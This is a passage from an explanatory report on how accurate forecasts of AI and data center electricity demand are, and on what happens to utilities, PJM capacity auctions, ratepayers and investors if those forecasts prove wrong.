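The calculation is only a rough illustration, but it weakens the analogy with the 2010s. Efficiency improved by about 25% a year then and electricity consumption stayed flat, whereas the IEA puts AI's efficiency gains at tenfold or more a year and consumption is rising fast. Although the two measures aren't strictly comparable, they show that rapid efficiency gains don't by themselves keep electricity use down.

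One reason is that efficiency saves electricity only if operators respond by running fewer machines or running them less. Many companies did this when they moved to the cloud in the 2010s, but AI companies have so far done the opposite. According to Koomey, Schmidt and Das (2025), in a report also titled *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, buyers in the early AI boom bought every server the industry could make, and researchers used all their efficiency gains to build more capable models. While accelerators remain scarce, a more efficient model frees some of them for other work, so they keep drawing power.

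This also weakens the criticism that the main forecasts ignore efficiency. LBNL and the IEA base their forecasts on expected chip shipments, so software that halves the computations needed per answer should lower those forecasts only if companies then buy fewer chips or leave more of them idle.

Some of the old sources of savings are nearly exhausted as well. AI facilities already have a PUE of about 1.14, so eliminating all the energy used for cooling and power conversion would cut their electricity use by only 12%. Hardware efficiency is also improving more slowly. Koomey and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of computing doubled every 1.6 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years after that. They see much more room for improvement in software, algorithms and specialized chips, and cite a calculation that such changes could speed up matrix multiplication, a common mathematical operation,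 60,000-fold. Few whole applications will improve that much, but AI computation consists largely of matrix multiplication.

### Does efficiency cause more use?

Greater efficiency can make a service cheaper, and people may then use more of it, which is called the rebound effect. If a task needs half as much energy but people do 40% more of it, energy consumption falls by 30% instead of 50%. If they do more than twice as much, consumption rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in the 19th century.

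Koomey and colleagues reject the claim that more efficient computing always leads to higher consumption. Energy is only one of the costs of computing, so improving energy efficiency alone lowers the price much less than people assume. If electricity made up a tenth of the cost of an AI task, halving the electricity used would make the task 5% cheaper, which is unlikely to double demand. They attribute the growth in consumption to new technology that offers large benefits at falling cost, and add that this technology often replaces older technology that also used energy.

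This argument works well for better cooling, which saves electricity and little else. It is weaker for improvements in models and software, because an answer that takes half as many computations also takes half as much time on an expensive chip. That lowers nearly the whole cost of an answer, so a large increase in demand is plausible. Koomey and colleagues would attribute the increase to cheaper technology and others would call it a rebound, but utilities would have to supply the same electricity either way.

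The distinction matters more for predicting the effect of further efficiency gains. To measure a rebound, researchers would need to know how much people would have used AI without the efficiency gain. The best evidence would come from a provider that cut the price of an existing model on a known date without making it more capable. If its customers then did much more of the same work than customers of similar services whose prices had not changed, the difference would be a rebound. If use grew mainly when models gained new abilities at unchanged prices, that growth would probably have happened without the efficiency gain.

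Current data can't separate the effect of lower prices on AI use from the effect of better models. The IEA notes that major providers' revenue rose fivefold in a year, but it could have risen because lower prices attracted a great deal of extra use or because better models attracted new customers. Separating the two effects would take records of usage, prices and energy for each type of task, which AI companies do not publish.

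### How much electricity does a query use?

Public debate has centered on the energy used to answer one chatbot question. Early articles often quoted about 3 watt-hours (Wh), a figure from a 2023 paper by Alex de Vries-Gao, who researches the energy use of digital technology. He multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per web search by ten, because the chairman of Google's parent company had said that an exchange with an AI model probably cost ten times as much as a search. That remark was about cost rather than energy, and the search figure was 14 years old.

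Later estimates are about a tenth as high. Ritchie (2026), in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, compares several of them and finds that they converge on about 0.3 Wh for a typical text query:

| Source | Energy per query | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries-Gao, 2023 | About 3 Wh | An exchange with a chatbot, inferred from the cost and energy of web searches | Any measurement of chips or servers |
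| Epoch AI, a research group, 2025 | About 0.3 Wh | A typical ChatGPT text query, modeled from chip speed and power, with servers and cooling | Training; long documents and long reasoning use far more |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | An "average" ChatGPT query | Any account of the method or of what counts as a query |
| Google, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | The median text prompt to Gemini, including idle machines and cooling | Training, images, video, and networks outside the data center |

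Google's figure is the best documented. The company also reported that energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a Microsoft Research study, estimates a similar median of 0.31 Wh for large models in efficient commercial service. It finds that prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they assumed less efficient operation. Google and Microsoft both have an interest in low figures, but Epoch AI's independent estimate agrees with theirs.

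Critics were therefore right that the early figure was too high for ordinary questions. But LBNL and the IEA do not build their totals from per-query estimates, so this error does not show that forecasts of national demand are too high.

A median also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding requests use. If 99 prompts use 0.24 Wh each and one agent task uses 50 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is 0.74 Wh, three times as much. Ritchie estimates that a demanding agent task might use 100 Wh, including cooling and other equipment. Someone who ran 24 such tasks a day would use 2.4 kWh, or about 7% of the average American's share of national electricity use.

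Multiplying the electricity used by a typical chatbot query by the number of queries explains only a small part of AI's electricity use. Ritchie works through a calculation from the IEA's 2026 report in which 10 billion queries a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use 3.65 TWh a year. That is about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centers used in 2025. If the same 10 billion daily requests were agent tasks at 100 Wh each, they would use 365 TWh a year, more than twice what those data centers used. An estimate built this way depends almost entirely on the mix of tasks, which no one outside the companies knows.

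The other 98% is hard to trace. Training explains some of it, although even the largest models reportedly take less than a terawatt-hour each to train. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI that people use without asking for it, such as summaries in search results, social media feeds, advertising and content moderation, along with growing use by businesses.

### Calls for disclosure

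The researchers who make these estimates have long asked for better data. In 2020, Masanet called for closer monitoring of data centers' energy use, and in 2024 he, Koomey and Nuoa Lei wrote in the title of a paper in the journal Joule that energy analysts "need a data revolution". Shehabi and colleagues propose that data center researchers work with utilities, which meter the centers' electricity use. De Vries-Gao and Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher known for measuring the energy use of individual models, have pressed companies to publish more data. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose data more systematically so that it can improve its forecasts.

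European law has gone furthest in requiring companies to record their energy use. The EU requires data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. Since August 2025, its AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose AI models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. Regulators can request this documentation, but developers do not have to publish it.

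Forecasters would gain more from two kinds of data that a figure for the median prompt, however carefully measured, doesn't provide. A breakdown of annual consumption by training, simple queries, agents and video would show which of the trends in Koomey's identity dominates. Utilization rates for AI servers would narrow LBNL's range for 2030.

### Koomey's case for lower forecasts

In the August 2026 talk to Ohio manufacturers, Koomey judged that conventional forecasts are likely to be at the high end of the range of possible outcomes. Koomey accepts that data centers' electricity use is growing and expects impressive growth in the near term, but objects to the forecasts' assumption that AI will keep getting more useful as companies build bigger models and train them on more data.

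Koomey gives several reasons to doubt that electricity demand will surge. Companies have been selling AI services for much less than they cost to provide, and demand may weaken as prices rise. Developers have already used most of the good training data. Local opposition, the loss of tax breaks and a shortage of generating equipment could slow construction, and investors may lose patience if returns disappoint. Smaller models, specialized chips and less precise arithmetic could also deliver similar results with less electricity, and some of the work could move to phones and laptops. Koomey concedes that AI agents increase demand.

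Technology companies have paid for some of this work. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, funded the 2025 report, in which Koomey also acknowledges funding for other projects from AMD, Amazon, Microsoft, Cadence Design Systems and LBNL. It is unclear which way this would bias the conclusions, because chipmakers and cloud companies benefit both when the public worries less about their electricity use and when investors expect enormous demand for computing. Koomey has also been involved in the official forecasts. He co-wrote LBNL's 2016 and 2024 reports and reviewed a draft of the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*.

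The best reply is that consumption has kept growing even though these reasons for caution are not new. In their 2025 report, Koomey and colleagues added a note about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a model reportedly much cheaper to develop than its American rivals. They presented the model as a sign that innovation could reduce AI's future electricity use. Consumption at AI-focused data centers then rose by half within the year, though it might have risen even more without such advances.

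The same report used a projection it called extremely high, in which data centers use about 8% of US electricity in 2030. Smith and colleagues now put the share at 9.5% even with all their low assumptions combined. The percentages are not exactly comparable, because the 2025 report assumed rapid electrification of cars and heating, which raises total electricity use and lowers data centers' share. LBNL's forecast may also turn out to be wrong. Still, the 8% projection was too low to serve as an upper bound, since the official low case exceeded it within 18 months.

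Several of Koomey's other reasons concern how fast companies can build. The IEA's central projection already allows for bottlenecks, so these reasons count more against forecasts that assume every planned project will get power and chips. The doubts about prices and investors' returns are harder to dismiss, because LBNL's range does not include a fall in AI spending. Koomey also says nobody knows what AI's electricity use will be even a few years from now, and recommends planning for a wide range of outcomes, including a decline.

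## What follows for utilities, investors and AI computing if the forecasts are wrong?

If demand falls short of the forecasts, someone has to pay for unneeded power plants and lines. If demand exceeds them, data centers wait for power and blackouts become more likely. Who pays depends on how a state organizes its power system. In Georgia, a regulated monopoly owns power plants and recovers their cost from its customers, while in most of PJM's territory, independent companies own the plants and sell the electricity in a market.

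### Forty-year plants for fifteen-year customers

State regulators set a regulated utility's rates so that it can collect a certain revenue each year:

$$R = E + D + r \times B$$

$E$ is operating expenses, $D$ is depreciation, $B$ is the part of the utility's investment that customers have not yet paid off, and $r$ is the allowed return. The utility's profit comes from the last term.

A hypothetical $1 billion gas plant is depreciated evenly over 40 years and earns a 7.5% return. In the first year, customers pay $25 million in depreciation and $75 million in return, plus fuel and other expenses. If the plant serves a data center that leaves when its 15-year contract ends, $625 million of the construction cost remains to be recovered. Other customers would owe about $72 million the next year unless the utility found another buyer for the power. They would pay about $2.5 billion over 40 years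 if the data center never opened, but only about $200 million if it opened two years late. Regulators can make shareholders absorb costs they judge imprudent, but that is hard to justify for a plant they approved in advance. Large-load tariffs shift part of the risk to the developer through minimum bills and exit fees.

Georgia is taking this risk on a large scale. In December 2025 its regulators approved almost 10 GW of new supply for Georgia Power. The Associated Press reported that construction would cost $16.3 billion and that the regulators' staff estimated customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion over the following decades. The staff warned that household bills could rise by $20 a month or more if the expected demand did not come. Georgia Power promised that payments from large customers would save a typical household at least $8.50 a month.

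Its parent, Southern Company, had raised its five-year spending plan from $63 billion to $76 billion that summer. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade group for investor-owned utilities, put its members' planned investment for 2025 to 2029 at more than $1.1 trillion. Much of that money is for replacing old equipment or protecting lines from storms, so only part of it depends on data centers.

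### How a forecast raises bills in PJM

In PJM, a forecast can raise bills before anyone builds anything, because the grid operator uses its forecast of peak demand to decide how much to buy in its capacity auctions. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives these results:

| Year of delivery, from June | Price per MW-day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
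| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

A cap held down prices in the last three auctions. Without it, the latest auction would have cleared at nearly $555 and cost $29.7 billion, Utility Dive reports.

All sellers receive the same price, so extra demand raises the price of every megawatt. PJM bought 138,318 MW in the latest auction, so a price increase of $10 per MW-day would have added about $505 million to the cost (138,318 × $10 × 365). Data centers can therefore account for a much larger share of the cost than of the load.

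Joseph Bowring heads Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. He attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost, or 38%, to data centers, according to Utility Dive. Over four auctions their share was $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%. These figures cover both existing and forecast data centers, so they overstate the cost of forecasting errors alone. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) cites the monitor's analysis of an earlier auction, in which forecast data centers raised prices by 61% and existing and committed ones by only 4%. The association's estimate that forecasts for unbuilt data centers cost more than $47 billion over three years appears to be a mistake, because Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026) gives $47.2 billion as the entire cost of three auctions, with $23.1 billion attributable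 to data centers.

Customers will pay these charges whether or not the data centers open, but the charges are a limited part of the rise in power prices. Wholesale power in PJM cost $116.53 per MWh from January to July 2026, about $37 more than a year earlier. Utility Dive reports that the monitor attributes $10.48 of the 2026 price to data centers' effect on capacity costs. Even if that whole amount were new, it would account for only 28% of the increase, though this excludes data centers' effect on energy prices and transmission costs.

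Others blame PJM itself. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate in *Full of Cold Air* that errors in PJM's reliability model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a competing model of the grid.

Without the price cap, the price would have been 70% higher, so a slightly lower forecast would probably have left it at the cap. The cap also discourages the construction that would end the shortage. PJM fell 6.8 GW short of its target in the latest auction, which attracted only 525 MW of new capacity. Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new plants need significantly more than $325. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) says that uncertainty about data centers deters investors too. In April, federal regulators nevertheless extended the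 cap to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

### Who should pay?

Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Bowring says they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He wants data centers to contract for their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, would also keep data centers out of the regular auction if they bring no new supply.

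Utilities and power producers draw different conclusions, which fit their interests. The Edison Electric Institute says the market rewards plant owners without attracting enough supply, and some utilities want to own plants again. The independent producers' trade group says its members have proposed tens of gigawatts and blames delays on slow permits and grid connections. R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* points out that lower demand forecasts weaken the utilities' argument.

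PJM's planned purchase of backup supply shows how expensive a hasty commitment could be. The plan it filed in July 2026 allowed contracts of up to 15 years at an average of up to $555 per MW-day, according to the American Public Power Association. At those limits, 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. The 630 MW that analysts considered possible in November, after utilities had cut their forecasts, would cost about $1.9 billion over the same period. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that PJM had meant to start taking offers on September 30 but postponed the purchase after federal regulators questioned who would pay. The delay gave PJM time to correct the forecast.

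In November the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its regular December auction as well, until it removes data centers from the forecast. They warned that customers could otherwise face billions in unnecessary costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

### Data centers that can pause

A grid has to cover its highest peaks, so much of its equipment is idle at other times. If new data centers used less power during those peaks, utilities could serve them with fewer new plants. Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) at Duke University estimated how much load could fit in this way, in *Rethinking Load Growth*. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 grid areas that together serve about 95% of the US peak. They assumed that each area could always supply as much power as its highest past peak for the season. Then they added a constant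 new load and cut it back whenever the total exceeded that peak:

$$\text{curtailment rate} = \frac{\sum_t \max(0,\ D_t + L - P)}{8{,}760 \times L}$$

$D_t$ is existing demand in hour $t$, $L$ is the new load and $P$ is the past seasonal peak. They increased $L$ until the average curtailment rate reached a chosen limit:

| Share of yearly use given up | New load that fits | Hours a year with some curtailment | Average length |
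|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

In most of those hours, at least half of the new load could keep running. With a curtailment rate of 0.5%, the grid could in theory accommodate all 90 GW that utilities expect data centers to add by 2030. But that capacity is spread across the country, and PJM could accommodate only 18 GW at that rate, less than the roughly 30 GW of data center load it has projected. Norris and colleagues also leave out transmission limits and plant outages, and a plant that met a peak in 2019 may have closed since. Their results are a first estimate, and a utility would still need to study each site.

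Flexible data centers make forecasting errors cheaper because the utility can postpone expensive construction. It will have built less if the data centers never open, and if more open than it expected, they reduce their use more often while it builds. Capacity for 1 GW costs about $119 million a year at PJM's latest price, and curtailing 0.5% of that load would remove 43,800 MWh of computing a year. Curtailment would therefore be cheaper than buying capacity if the lost computing were worth less than about $2,700 per MWh.

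So far, high prices have not brought out much flexibility in PJM. In its July auction, demand response, meaning customers paid to cut their use at peak times, fell by 277 MW to 7,365 MW. PJM also proposed to curtail new large loads that lacked matching generation. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that regulators rejected this in October because it appeared to discriminate and intruded on the states' authority. Developers have more reason to accept curtailment if it gets them connected sooner, and Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that they are becoming more open to it.

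### What the federal government is doing

The Energy Department has treated a shortage as the greater danger. In a July 2025 report, it warned that outages could rise from about 8 hours a year to more than 800 by 2030 if 104 GW of plants closed as scheduled. It assumed 50 GW of new data center load, well below the utilities' 90 GW, so the warning does not depend on the highest load forecasts. Critics objected instead to its assumptions about supply. The department assumed that all announced closures would happen, although owners often delay them when prices rise, and it counted only new plants that were already far along.

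Since May 2025 the Department of Energy has also used emergency powers to keep old plants from closing, with orders that last up to 90 days and that it has repeatedly renewed. Its Order No. 202-26-40 (2026) kept two units of the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania available from August 23 to November 20, 2026. Opponents say there is no emergency and that customers are paying for plants that their owners had judged uneconomic. The Campbell coal plant in Michigan had a net cost of about $80 million in its first four months under such an order, according to its owner. These orders have one advantage over new plants as insurance against a wrong forecast, because the government can let them lapse if the load doesn't arrive.

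The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, has moved more cautiously. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed it to consider national rules for connecting large loads. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their own rules. Sorg and Paullin (2026) note in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that this was less than the Trump administration wanted. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) explains that the orders don't change any rules by themselves. But the reforms FERC seeks include better load forecasting, according to the National Law Review.

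The grid operators replied in November. PJM proposed studying new large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexibility, supply that data centers bring themselves, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC has not yet decided on these plans.

Two smaller steps would help more directly with forecasting. FERC has accepted PJM's definition of a registry of large loads, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026). The Energy Department wants PJM to continuously track which projects open, shrink, fall behind schedule or disappear, so that PJM can charge the customers responsible for new generation, according to Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026). Such records would also let outsiders check forecasts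 against results, as Georgia's records already do.

### What investors are betting on

Investors reacted to the prospect of lower electricity demand on January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Shares in the power producer Vistra fell 28% that day. Constellation Energy, the largest US operator of nuclear plants, and GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, each lost about 21%. Investors reasoned that if a good model needed far less computing, AI companies would buy fewer chips and less electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied with a post invoking the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it.

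In the following weeks the largest technology companies announced higher spending, and by that autumn all three stocks had traded above their levels before the drop. The recovery is only partial evidence that the sellers had misjudged electricity demand, because PJM's high capacity prices also raised producers' earnings.

The IEA found that AI has not generally raised energy companies' share prices since the launch of ChatGPT, because its demand is too small compared with the whole sector. Valuations have become more closely tied to AI for makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, some nuclear companies and some energy startups. Investors in these companies would be among the first to lose if forecasts fell. Shareholders in regulated utilities have more protection, since customers pay for approved plants. Shareholders in independent producers have less, and their returns also depend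 on PJM's rules. Constellation expects about $2.2 billion from the latest capacity auction, but analysts at Jefferies, an investment bank, expect reforms that would lower capacity prices.

Political opposition has become another risk. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress the same night. New restrictions on construction could leave energy investors with less electricity demand than they expected, even if demand for AI stays strong.

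The analytics firm Orennia estimates that 191 GW of planned data centers, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, face new risk since the elections (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Many of them might never have been built anyway. The IEA notes that technology companies can no longer fund the buildout from their own balance sheets, so a loss of investor confidence could itself make the forecasts too high by slowing construction.

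### If power falls short

For AI companies, electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a 1 GW data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. Spread over five years, those products cost $7 billion a year. At a load factor of 80% and a price of $80 per MWh, the electricity costs about $560 million a year. Paying twice as much for power for a year is therefore cheaper than leaving the chips idle for two months, which helps explain why developers request more power than they need.

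Judging by the same figures, data centers seem able to afford brief curtailment. Their equipment costs about $1,000 per MWh of electricity used, well below the $2,700 at which curtailment would stop being worthwhile in PJM. But a company that earned three times its equipment cost, or about $3,000 per MWh, would rather pay for capacity than curtail.

Epoch AI has studied whether power will limit the training of larger models. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training drew about 27 MW. If past growth continued, the largest model of 2030 would take about 5,000 times as much computation. They expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the gain, and training to last three times as long:

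$$27\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 5.6\ \text{GW}$$

They thought a single campus might have 1 to 5 GW by then, and a network of sites 2 to 45 GW, so training on that scale looked feasible if companies could spread it over several places. In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI raised the estimate to between 4 and 16 GW for the largest training runs of 2030. Inference is easier to place because separate sites can answer separate requests, but it still adds to total power demand.

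In a later essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), Epoch AI researchers argued that power is unlikely to stop the expansion. Electricity is such a small part of companies' costs that they can afford expensive gas, solar panels with batteries, or flexible grid connections. The argument is more persuasive about price than about timing, since turbines and transmission lines take time to build even when companies can pay for them.

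Executives have described power as a more immediate problem. Nadella said in late 2025 that Microsoft could end up with chips it could not plug in. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called power the company's biggest constraint. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI staff that he wanted 250 GW of capacity by 2033, more than a quarter of the peak demand that planners expect for the whole US in 2030.

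These executives all benefit if governments speed up permits and investors believe that demand is nearly unlimited. Altman has also invested in nuclear energy companies. Huang argues that when power is scarce, customers earn more by buying the most efficient chips, which is a reason to replace older Nvidia products with new ones. Nadella's and Jassy's remarks are better evidence than Altman's target because both men were describing an obstacle to their own companies' sales. Their remarks show that power was scarce at the time, but a forecast for 2030 could still be too high.

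Gas plants at data centers can relieve only part of a shortage. In *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*, Wilden (2026) reports that Bank of America expects demand to exceed planned utility additions by more than 100 GW through 2030. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply only 15 to 27 GW worldwide by then. Only about a fifth of the US projects it tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection also needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. Turbine orders already rose 70% in 2025.

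Chip supply may limit data centers before power supply does. If the memory shortage limits chip production through 2027, some data centers will have grid connections they cannot fully use, and utilities will see less load than they planned for. If memory supply then recovers faster than the grid expands, finished chips will sit unused until power is available, and forecasts based on chip shipments, such as LBNL's, will overstate electricity use even if demand for computing is as strong as they assume.
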